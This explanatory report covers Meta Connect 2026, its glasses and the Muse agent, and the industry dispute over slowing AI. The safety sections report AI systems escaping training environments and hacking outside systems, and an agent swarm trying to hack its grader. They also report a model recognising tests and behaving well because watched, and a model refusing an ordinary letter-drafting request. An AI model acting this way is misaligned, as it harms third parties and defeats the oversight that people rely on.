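# Meta Connect 2026: VR glasses, new smart glasses, the Muse Charm and the dispute over them

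## What Meta announced at Connect 2026

Meta Connect is the annual conference at which Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, shows its new devices to developers and the press. The 2026 conference ran on 23 and 24 September at the company's campus in Menlo Park, California, as announced in Meta's *Save the Date* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, gave the keynote on the first day. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, demonstrated the largest new product. Bosworth also runs Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's glasses and virtual-reality (VR) devices.

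That product was the Meta VR Glasses, which weigh about 100 grams, cost $1,299.99 and go on sale in spring 2027. Zuckerberg also showed a new line of Ray-Ban smart glasses, including Ray-Ban Meta Audio, Meta's first pair without a camera. The keynote closed with the Muse Charm, which few people expected. Herrera (2026), in *Meta announces new lightweight virtual reality glasses to one-up Apple's Vision Pro*, described it as a small handheld device made to fit on a keychain and said Meta had built only a few working units.

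The Charm takes its name from Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta had launched in the United States two weeks earlier, on 8 September. Zuckerberg spent much of the hardware event on the agent, calling it the centerpiece of the company's vision and presenting the devices as ways to access Muse.

### Three kinds of device and one agent

Smart glasses look like ordinary glasses. The frame holds microphones, small speakers and usually a camera, and the glasses connect to an AI assistant. Most models have no screen, so the wearer asks a question aloud and hears the answer. People also use them to take photos hands-free, make calls or listen to podcasts.

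A few smart glasses also have a display. The Meta Ray-Ban Display has a small translucent screen in the right lens, so the wearer can read a message while seeing the street behind it.

VR devices put a screen in front of each eye and fill the wearer's view with a film, a game or a set of work windows. The wearer sees the room only as video from cameras on the outside. The Meta VR Glasses are in this group, although they are called glasses. They weigh only 100 grams because the processor, storage and battery are in a separate pocket unit, the puck, connected by a cable. Hardly anyone will walk around town in them, so the dispute over cameras in public places mostly concerns smart glasses.

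An AI agent can carry out tasks for a user. Where a chatbot can suggest restaurants, an agent with access to the user's calendar and a booking service can reserve the table. Muse users who connect it to their Google Workspace, bank accounts and other services can have it fill out forms, make reservations and pay bills at no charge, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Muse does this work on a computer in Meta's cloud, so the device the user holds or wears needs little more than a microphone, a speaker and a connection, and can be as small as a keychain charm.

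Zuckerberg says this leads to "personal superintelligence", by which he means a highly capable agent that serves one person's goals. He told the audience in September that "millions" had tried Muse. A day earlier, the technology news site The Information had reported more than 500,000 users in the first week. Both figures can be true, since a second week had passed and "tried" is a loose word. In October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, as Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reported. That figure doesn't show how many of them use Muse regularly.

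### Products, prices and dates

The table below draws mainly on the list of announcements in *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a VR trade site's running tracker of the event. Where the table lists only the United States, Meta gave a US price, but other countries may get the product too. "Date passed" means the product's announced sale date has passed.

| Product | Price | Sale date Meta gave | Countries | Early December 2026 |
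|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta VR Glasses | $1,299.99 | Spring 2027 | United States; Meta's pages for other regions give early 2027 | Not on sale |
| Muse Charm | No price yet | In time for the 2026 holidays | No list yet | Due by the end of the year |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio (no camera) | From $349 | 13 October 2026 | United States | Date passed |
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | From $449 | 23 September 2026 | United States | On sale |
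| Meta Adventurer with plug-in case | $249 | 23 October 2026 | United States | Date passed |
| Meta Glasses, LISA and Kylie Jenner Ivory styles | From $399 | No date given | United States | Unclear |
| Meta Glasses, existing range | From $299 in the United States | 23 September 2026; Brazil later | New: Singapore, South Korea, Mexico, United Arab Emirates | On sale; Brazil to follow |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | $799 | 30 September 2025 | United States | On sale |
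| Meta Ray-Ban Display | CA$1,149; £749 | 23 September 2026 | Canada; United Kingdom | On sale |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | €899 | 13 October 2026 | France, Italy, Germany | Date passed |

Meta's record gives some reason to trust the October dates. According to the same tracker, which covers the promises from every Connect since 2023, all five products that Meta announced with both a price and a date shipped on time. The Muse Charm had neither a price nor a firm date, so that record doesn't help in judging it. Bloomberg's sources expected the Charm to cost about as much as a smartwatch.

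Launches in new countries have gone less smoothly. In September 2025, Meta planned to bring the Ray-Ban Display to Canada, France, Italy and the United Kingdom in early 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta Connect 2025 live updates* (2025). It then paused all four launches and revived the plan, adding Germany, only at this year's event. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), by the analyst firm Techsponential, attributes the delay to supply, since the glasses had been sold out almost since launch, and Meta now says production is catching up.

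The new Ray-Bans with a camera start at $70 more than last year's. The Ray-Ban pair without a camera costs $100 less than the new ones with a camera, but $100 more than the Meta Adventurer, the cheapest pair with a camera in the table.

### From the metaverse to Muse

Facebook, Inc. changed its name to Meta in October 2021. The new name referred to the metaverse, shared virtual worlds that people would enter through VR headsets for work, games and company. Facebook reached most of its users through phones whose software Apple and Google control, and Techsponential describes the renaming as a bid for a platform that the company could control. When the metaverse failed to become that platform, investment moved towards smart glasses.

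The smart glasses had a more modest start in the same year, 2021, when Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley, released their first camera glasses, Ray-Ban Stories. The Ray-Ban Meta line replaced them in 2023. The partnership gave Meta frames that people already liked and shops to sell them in. Meta strengthened it in 2025 by buying about 3% of EssilorLuxottica for some $3.5 billion, a figure from eWeek's *Meta Launches $299 Smart Glasses as Apple, Google Prepare Their Own* (2026).

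At Connect 2025, Meta introduced the second generation of its Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which started at $379 and had up to twice the battery life of the first. It also introduced the $799 Ray-Ban Display, the first glasses it sold with a built-in screen.

In June 2026, Meta launched Meta Glasses, the first range under its own brand, starting at $299. EssilorLuxottica still helps to make them. Meta described them as its first glasses to launch with an assistant running on Muse Spark, the first AI model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Around the launch, Meta hinted at a version without a camera, which could be cheaper and allow new frame shapes, according to MacRumors' *Meta Launches Its Own $299 Smart Glasses Ahead of Apple's Debut* (2026). Ray-Ban Meta Audio followed three months later.

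At Connect 2026, Zuckerberg said that when Meta began building glasses, it expected the metaverse to arrive before AI superintelligence and set its priorities to match. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse, AI glasses and VR device updates at Connect 2026* that, according to Zuckerberg, advances in AI then forced a new approach. He said the company had decided to "focus a little bit less on metaverse for now" and would build fewer VR devices, releasing them only when it had a real breakthrough to offer. He also conceded that many people do not much want to wear a headset.

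"A little bit less" is an understatement. Meta closed three of its game studios during the year, and the Connect line-up included no big-budget exclusive game like those it used to sell alongside its headsets. Still, Meta seems unlikely to be leaving VR, since it made a $1,299.99 pair of VR glasses the main hardware of its keynote.

### What the change of course has cost

Reality Labs has lost more than $85 billion since 2021, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence*. In July, TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put the total close to $88 billion. The totals most likely differ because they start from different dates.

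Neither total includes the third quarter of 2026. Reality Labs lost $4.129 billion on revenue of $443 million that quarter, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. The division spent about ten dollars for every dollar it took in, and its losses to date come to roughly $90 billion.

DoNews's quarterly figures agree with Meta's own. DoNews reported that Facebook, Instagram and the other apps earned $17.117 billion. Subtracting the Reality Labs loss leaves $12.988 billion, which is the operating income Meta (2026) reported for the whole company in its third-quarter results.

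Meta plans to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026. Even the low end of that range exceeds Reality Labs' total losses over more than five years. Gerut (2026) noted in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that capital spending in the third quarter was $34.9 billion, nearly double the amount a year earlier.

Comparing Reality Labs' losses with Meta's capital spending can mislead. A loss is the amount by which a division's costs exceed its revenue. Capital spending buys things that last, such as data centers, and their cost is spread over several years in the profit figures. Meta's data centers also serve its advertising business, which funds all of this. The two numbers give a sense of the company's current priorities, but they do not mean that Meta moved $145 billion from VR to Muse. Meta still expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion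 this year and about $15 billion in 2027, which is a cut but far from a withdrawal.

Meta was not short of profit either, although its operating income for the quarter fell 37% from a year earlier. Operating income would have risen without a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general. But after capital spending, $2.12 billion more cash went out than came in.

### What did not appear

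Meta announced no new Quest VR headset and did not change the prices of current models. Reports before the event had already placed the next gaming model, the Quest 4, in 2027 at the earliest. Meta will have no new VR hardware to sell over the 2026 holidays, since the VR Glasses do not arrive until spring.

Meta did not announce a new Ray-Ban Display, although some reporting before the show had pointed to one. Instead, it offered software updates for the 2025 model and expanded availability to five more countries. This is the more notable omission because the Display is the only model of Meta's smart glasses that can show an agent's work on a screen, so it would seem the natural partner for Muse. Meta had only just caught up with demand for the first version and may have seen little reason to replace it.

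Muse was also less present in the hardware than the keynote implied, and in September reaching it through the devices was still largely a plan. Meta previewed Muse on smart glasses, and Zuckerberg said that voice conversations with it would come soon, as would its integration into the VR devices' operating system.

There are three main positions on whether that plan is a good one. Meta argues that everyone should have a capable personal agent, and that glasses and other wearable devices are the best way to use it. Advocates of slower AI development argue that companies are building powerful systems faster than anyone can make them safe, and that Meta's promise of superintelligence for billions of people adds to the danger. Critics of camera glasses object that a wearer can record people nearby without their knowledge or consent.

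## Meta's case for a personal AI agent in wearable devices

Zuckerberg described the idea behind Muse more than a year before he had the product. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that the rest of the decade would probably determine whether superintelligence (AI more capable than people) became "a tool for personal empowerment", which he said Meta wanted, or a force for replacing large parts of society.

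A year later Meta began to advertise the idea. On 23 July 2026 Zuckerberg published a Facebook post and a video ad. According to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026), they were part of a larger campaign of paid advertising and press coverage. In the ad, Meta rejected the view that AI will make people less connected or leave them behind. "Call us optimists, call us dreamers," it said, citing Facebook's "22 years and 3.5 billion people" as grounds for optimism. Five days later, Zuckerberg repeated the message in an opinion piece for The Wall Street Journal, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026).

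Meta made its full case on 10 August in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words signed "Mark". The timing was awkward because a Meta model had hacked another company days before, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. The photograph accompanying Fried (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*, shows the essay's title on a slide behind Zuckerberg at Connect. Meta has also used the title to announce its gift of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to blind American veterans.

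### The argument in five steps

The following list sets out Zuckerberg's argument, drawing on the keynote, the essay and Meta's earlier statements about glasses. He has not published it as a list.

1. People prosper when they have the power to pursue their own aims. Major advances rarely come from established institutions alone, Zuckerberg writes, and he points to "the brothers in a bicycle shop who believed people could fly".
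2. The highest purpose of superintelligence is creation and invention, not automation. A person can ask only so many questions in a day, but there is no limit to the useful things a superintelligence could invent for that person.
3. Each person should therefore have a highly capable agent. People disagree about what makes a good life, so no single system, and no small group of experts, can choose well for all of them. Spreading the technology widely also keeps anyone from dominating. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court while in the wrong; if everyone had one, cases would turn more on their merits.
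4. An agent can help more when it has access to what its user sees and hears.
5. Glasses are the natural place for such an agent. They have a camera near the eyes and speakers near the ears, and they leave the hands free. Meta (2025) called them "the only form factor that lets your AI see what you see".

At Connect, Zuckerberg put the first three steps into one sentence and summed up the mood as "we are optimists because we believe in people", as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*. He was also setting Meta apart from rivals that had just called for a coordinated slowdown. In the essay, Zuckerberg writes very little about glasses. He mentions that people will reach their agents "through any device, including your glasses", before turning to jobs, national security and the control of AI.

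### What Zuckerberg promises

He predicts that employment will grow over time. Companies may get smaller, but there would be more of them, and a few people with good agents could run a sizable business. His examples of future jobs include one-person studios that design toys or furniture and "personal biologists" who formulate treatments for individual patients. He admits that adapting will be hard. He cites "recent statistics," which he doesn't name, as evidence that people's abilities may grow as fast as automation does.

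On education, he promises everyone a patient tutor with the equivalent of a PhD in every subject. Children would get extra help that only families with money can buy now, and adults could learn the skills for a new job.

The largest promises are about health. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century. He now expects that to happen much sooner, citing the open-source biological models released by Biohub, the couple's research organization. But Biohub is a philanthropic project, so its results are poor evidence of what Muse will do for anyone's health. He describes more modest uses for his own agent, which he says monitors his sleep and gives him feedback on his training.

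Relationships get the least detail. Meta says the agent will work around the clock to improve them and that glasses will keep the wearer "present in the moment". Each weekend, Zuckerberg's agent plans a recipe for him and his 8-year-old daughter, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described a future that "sounds less social than ever".

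TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* said it was unclear how the promised agents would work. Meta launched Muse four weeks after the essay, so readers can now check parts of the argument against a product.

### Invention and errands

Zuckerberg bases his claim that empowered people prosper on history. He writes that people have feared being left behind at every great advance, and that each time more of them shared in greater prosperity. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) pointed out that he was treating AI like earlier disruptive technologies at a time when AI systems were breaking out of the closed environments built to contain them. If AI is fundamentally different from those technologies, the precedents are weaker evidence, and much of the disagreement between Zuckerberg and advocates of a slowdown is about whether it is.

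Ranking invention above automation is a value judgment that many people who dislike Meta would share, but it does not describe Muse very well. At Connect, Meta's executives showed the agent helping with everyday life, and the tasks Huamani and Ortutay list are automation: planning travel, booking reservations and ordering groceries, with partners such as OpenTable and Ticketmaster. A defender could answer that automating your own chores is nothing like having your employer automate your job, and that you can spend the hours saved making things. Muse can also write software in the background for people who have never written any.

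Zuckerberg argues that limited computing power will favor invention over replacing workers. If people can use that power to invent "incredibly valuable new things", he reasons, using it to replace existing workers would be a waste. This holds only if invention is more profitable. A company that can save a salary by spending less than that on computing has good reason to do so. Meta's planned pricing would not change that. Zuckerberg wants to auction extra computing so that it goes to whatever people "collectively find most valuable", but an auction measures value by what bidders will pay, and a firm automating its call center may well outbid a teenager designing a robot.

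### Whose power

The brothers in the bicycle shop owned their tools. Muse's users do not own Muse, which runs on Meta's models in Meta's cloud.

Meta didn't have to host Muse itself. Muse began as an agent that Zuckerberg and two colleagues put together at home from open-source tools, according to 龙's article *扎克伯格谈Muse* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone with enough skill can do the same and run the agent entirely on their own hardware. Zuckerberg's reason for hosting it is that most people never will. He told the journalist Alex Heath, in Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, that he doesn't expect billions of people to buy a Mac Studio and set it up at home. He is surely right, and an agent that only hobbyists can run would not empower many people. But users give up some control in exchange for the convenience of a hosted agent.

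Zuckerberg has three answers to the worry that this leaves the power with Meta. One is privacy. Each user's agent works on a separate cloud computer, the Muse Secure VM, and he says that "even Meta cannot see the content that is in there". That claim has to be checked against the evidence on Muse's safeguards, but even if it holds up perfectly, Meta could still raise the price, change the model, drop a partner or end the service. Meta already has this kind of control over WhatsApp, which Zuckerberg offers as the model, even though encryption stops it from reading users' messages.

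Another answer concerns alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Zuckerberg defines it as helping each person achieve their own goals, "not ours", within legal and safety limits. He complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Muse's users can also change its voice and basic personality. This gives users real control and is probably the best part of his case, but Meta sets the safety limits and users have no vote on them.

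His third answer is governance. He writes that no one, including him, should make decisions about superintelligence alone, and that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. This arrangement gives users no seat either. He also acknowledges that Meta is "a founder-controlled company". A board can restrain a founder on a particular release, but a founder who controls the votes can usually change the board.

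Meta's plan to earn money from Muse's purchases complicates its promise to serve the user's goals. Zuckerberg told Sources that Meta would eventually take "a very small cut" of these purchases, possibly paid by the seller. Muse might then have to choose between two restaurants when only one would earn Meta a fee. Meta may well keep the fee from influencing the choice, but the user would have a hard time telling whether it had.

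Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026) identified a wider difficulty the day after the essay appeared. Personal agents need enormous data centers, which favor the biggest companies, so a plan to distribute superintelligence could end in a more centralized platform. This should worry Zuckerberg by his own reasoning, because he wants many agents that check one another. A billion agents running on one company's model would share its flaws and its owner, and they would be a weak check on that owner. He partly allows for this when he writes that several leading labs with different values would improve the balance, and he says Meta will resume releasing some open-source models. A good open model that people could run elsewhere would support his argument more than any promise about Meta's own servers.

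### Does the agent have to be worn?

People began using Muse as an app before it was available in a wearable device. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter piece on the keynote, noted that the app had reached the top of Apple's and other app stores in September, and called smart glasses a "Science Project" for now. Most errands don't require a camera. Paying a bill, for example, requires access to the account, and seeing the user's surroundings doesn't help.

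Glasses suit some of Zuckerberg's own examples better than others. They work well for baking because the cook's hands are covered in flour, the bowl is in front of the camera and a spoken answer is enough. They work badly for training because an agent has to see him to comment on his technique, and the camera faces away from the wearer, so a phone propped against the wall would do better.

The better reason for wearing the device is that it can give the agent a continuous view. People don't hold up a phone all day, so an agent on a phone gets only what its user thinks to show it. An agent with a steady view could keep track of where the keys are or offer useful information without being asked. This fits how Muse already works, since it runs at intervals to check on its user's goals and advance unfinished tasks. This use also imposes the most on bystanders, because they would be in view too.

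An agent that knows more about its user also has more to keep private, a point Zuckerberg raised in the interview that 龙 describes. An agent that books a table may know that its user is pregnant or has an allergy, and it should share only what the booking requires. Zuckerberg called this discretion basic social skill and said that companies training agents mainly to write code often leave it out.

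Meta's design weakens the claim that glasses are the natural home of a personal agent. On current models, an exchange ends after one reply. Once Muse arrives, the agent will keep working after the wearer has spoken and report back later, but it can do that just as well for someone holding a phone or the Charm. Meta also sells glasses that let an agent hear but not see. *The M-pire Strikes Back* (Siegler, 2026), a favorable column on the keynote, treated glasses as "one endpoint" among several. That seems about right, though glasses are well suited to tasks where the wearer's hands are busy or the view matters.

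### What Meta stands to gain

Glasses would help Meta even if they did little for the agent. Most people now use Muse on phones, so Meta still depends on Apple and Google, a dependence it hoped the metaverse would end. Zuckerberg has long predicted that wearable devices will replace phones. He was making that case when Meta unveiled Orion, a prototype pair of augmented-reality glasses, well before Muse existed (The Verge, *Why Mark Zuckerberg thinks AR glasses will replace your phone*). Meta was therefore pursuing glasses before it had the agent as a reason for them. In another column, Siegler called the argument for glasses "a bit backed into", since they are the one form in which Meta has had some success and, above all, they are not a phone. He doesn't expect the iPhone to fade into the background soon.

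The other motive is income beyond advertising. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", although advertising had brought in $59.36 billion in a quarter. At Connect, Zuckerberg said Meta did not intend to put ads in Muse. Meta plans to earn money from its cut of transactions and a subscription for heavy users. Siegler noticed that Zuckerberg called this the current plan, so it could change.

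Meta has not announced the size of its cut of purchases made through Muse. If it were 1%, Muse would have to handle about $5.9 trillion of purchases every quarter to match Meta's advertising revenue, so advertising will probably pay for the agent for years to come. Muse can also help the advertising business, since users can connect it to the tools for buying ads on Facebook and Instagram.

Meta also has advantages that most AI companies lack. Bosworth told Big Technology that to win, a company needs a product, distribution and a good consumer experience as well as a first-rate model, and that most competitors have only one of the four. He acknowledged that Meta was renting models from some of those competitors. Axios observed in July that several large AI companies had been turning to business customers. The argument that superintelligence belongs in everybody's hands is convenient for a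 company whose apps people already use. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the steps that lead to Meta's products more carefully than the ones about human flourishing.

### Meta's record

Critics mostly reply that Meta has made this claim before. Huxiu's *今年最激动人心的AI 宣言，来自科技圈最不受待见的人* ("The year's most exciting AI manifesto, from the least-liked man in tech", 2026) gave three reasons for caution. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Hate speech on Facebook helped to incite violence in Myanmar. And Meta has faced years of complaints that its apps are addictive for teenagers. Each time, the company had described its products as a way of giving people power.

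Roy Austin, Meta's former vice president of civil rights, wrote that at first glance the essay is "deeply optimistic, empowering, and refreshing", but the title of his piece, *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, shows his skepticism (Austin, 2026). Even Siegler, who thought Muse made the old language of empowerment believable for once, wrote that Meta's social products had hurt many people, "perhaps millions", and that distrust of the company is a big problem for an agent that needs access to its users' private lives.

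None of this refutes the five steps. Everyone might be better off with a personal agent, and glasses might be a good place for it, but Meta could still be the wrong company to run it. Meta can hardly call its record irrelevant to that last point, since its own campaign offered 22 years of history as a reason for confidence. Meta promised in its July ad that "while technology will change, our intention behind it never will", which won't reassure people who think the intention was growth.

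Meta's best answer is that Muse requires less trust from users than Facebook did. If the company cannot read data on the Secure VM, a leak like the one to Cambridge Analytica becomes much harder. Zuckerberg says he personally helped recruit Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging service Signal, to work on the system. It could also help that Muse earns money from transactions rather than advertising, because Meta then has no need to keep people scrolling, although it does have a reason to encourage them to spend.

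Zuckerberg told Sources that he wants Meta's youth-safety settlement to become a common framework, with YouTube and TikTok under the same restrictions. He argued that stricter rules on Instagram alone would send teenagers elsewhere. This is sensible policy, but it also suggests that competition limits how far Meta will go by itself to protect its users, and in the essay Zuckerberg calls AI "likely the most competitive industry in history".

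## The case for slowing AI development, and Zuckerberg's answer

Zuckerberg believes competition will help keep AI safe. Eleven days before Connect, the head of a rival company argued that commercial pressure was making the risks worse and called for slowing AI development. Leaders of three other labs backed his call.

Alarm about AI had grown over the summer, when OpenAI models twice escaped their training environments and hacked outside systems. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026).

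### What the rivals asked for

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve the most capable models, which the industry calls the "frontier". Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Hassabis was the most guarded and said the details still needed work.

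None of them asked for a halt. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and wants outsiders to confirm that they have. Altman expects progress to stay rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be". Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

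1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, with an office, a badge and a company laptop. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and OpenAI followed.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would have to help, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
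3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still, and a full pause hardest of all.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk would give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, since they have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them.

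### Why slow down, and why together

Amodei gives two reasons. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he fears it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. No one was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of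 dollars of damage.

That last part is one man's forecast for March to September 2027. The incident itself did happen, and Amodei says milder versions have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive or hack well enough to teach researchers much about the danger. He argues that today's models can, so researchers could make use of an extra year or two. The wait would also hold companies back less than it might seem. Amodei told the Dreamforce conference on 15 September that they were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that AI could already offer them.

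Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any leading lab could in theory slow down on its own at any time. But a lab that waits six months may lose customers to one that doesn't, and with them the money for its next model. Slowing down alone might also achieve very little, because perfecting its own agents would not protect the public from a rival's.

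The same logic applies to countries, where it weakens Amodei's case. He accepts that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call was a bid for rules that favor them, or an election stunt.

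### Zuckerberg's reply

Zuckerberg answered on X on 15 September, without naming Anthropic. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can do so on its own. He argued that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that a lab whose models cause harm faces "significant liability". As proof, he said Meta had held Muse back for several months to make it safe and secure, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this" first, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

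Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument at Dreamforce. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

At Connect, Zuckerberg returned to his essay's argument about power. Huamani and Ortutay reported him saying that the path to a safe future is to distribute the technology widely with "the right checks and balances", instead of "concentrating it in the hands of just a few". Three days later, Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he acknowledged that companies could pause development over safety concerns.

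Zuckerberg and Amodei both accept that a lab should sometimes slow down, and both worry about recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg wrote that one of the best ways to develop AI safely is to commit "the significant majority" of computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. He gave no figure, and a minority share can still be large. A quarter of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, for example, would be about $35 billion.

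### Promises without a speed limit

On 29 September, six days after Connect, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an industry agreement that Zuckerberg had coordinated. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he circulated the draft and that people familiar with the meeting described him as the accord's chief architect.

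*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that companies training frontier models should set up under the accord. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Zuckerberg had promised similar board oversight for Meta in his August essay.

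Amodei signed, as did Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon had people at the lunch but did not sign. The accord has no penalties or timeline, and Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". It moves him some way from the position that each lab can handle its own safety, because the signers also agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. But it doesn't address the pace of AI development, which was the point of Amodei's essay.

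Meta did not sign the next agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

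Meta's absence is easy to overstate. Google did not sign either, although Hassabis had backed Amodei, and the White House accord is if anything stricter on outside checks. Meta's absence matters more for the alerts, because a Meta model had hacked another company during the summer, and a promise to warn others promptly about such events would have required little of Meta.

### Whether one lab can be safe alone

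Zuckerberg's point about customers holds for faults that customers notice. Someone whose agent ignores instructions will stop using it. But Hugging Face was not the customer in the OpenAI incident, and the models that have broken out of their test environments did so before they went on sale, when the market has little influence over a lab.

Liability reaches further, since a victim can sue without being a customer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability isn't enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up". One reason is that a company can pay only what it has. If a botnet did the damage Amodei fears, the bill could bankrupt most labs and still leave victims unpaid, so the threat of a lawsuit would be weakest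 for the worst outcomes.

The Muse delay is evidence that a lab can tolerate a delay. It shows less about the danger that worries Amodei, because Meta held back a product, while the incidents he cites happened in training and testing. Meta disclosed its own testing incident in early August, while, by Zuckerberg's account, it was holding Muse back for safety.

Meta has written rules for stopping. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the company said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to cause a catastrophe through a cyberattack or chemical or biological weapons. If a model would help significantly but not be enough by itself, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. This is the sort of self-restraint Zuckerberg has in mind, but Meta decides whether a model is that dangerous. Read literally, "uniquely" would also exempt a model from the stopping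 rule if a rival had already released one with the same dangerous ability.

Meta replaced that framework in 2026 with one that also covers loss of control, and used it to clear Muse Spark for release in April. Meta's announcement of the model disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta concluded that this was not a reason to withhold the model. Publishing the result counts in Meta's favor, but good behavior in a test is weaker evidence when the model detects that it is being tested.

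The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, gave Meta's overall safety work a D in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. The highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic. The grades predate Muse Spark.

Some of the best evidence for Zuckerberg's view now comes from Anthropic. In November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay the first stage of training its own next model by at least six weeks, until January. No law or agreement required it to do this. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, Parekh noted, although one morning's trading proves little.

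Yet Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has chosen two weeks for itself. That is roughly what his theory of competition would predict. Anthropic describes its own measures as first steps, so the gap may close. Mowshowitz is harsher, saying that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while trying to lead a race towards safety, and that its standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate".

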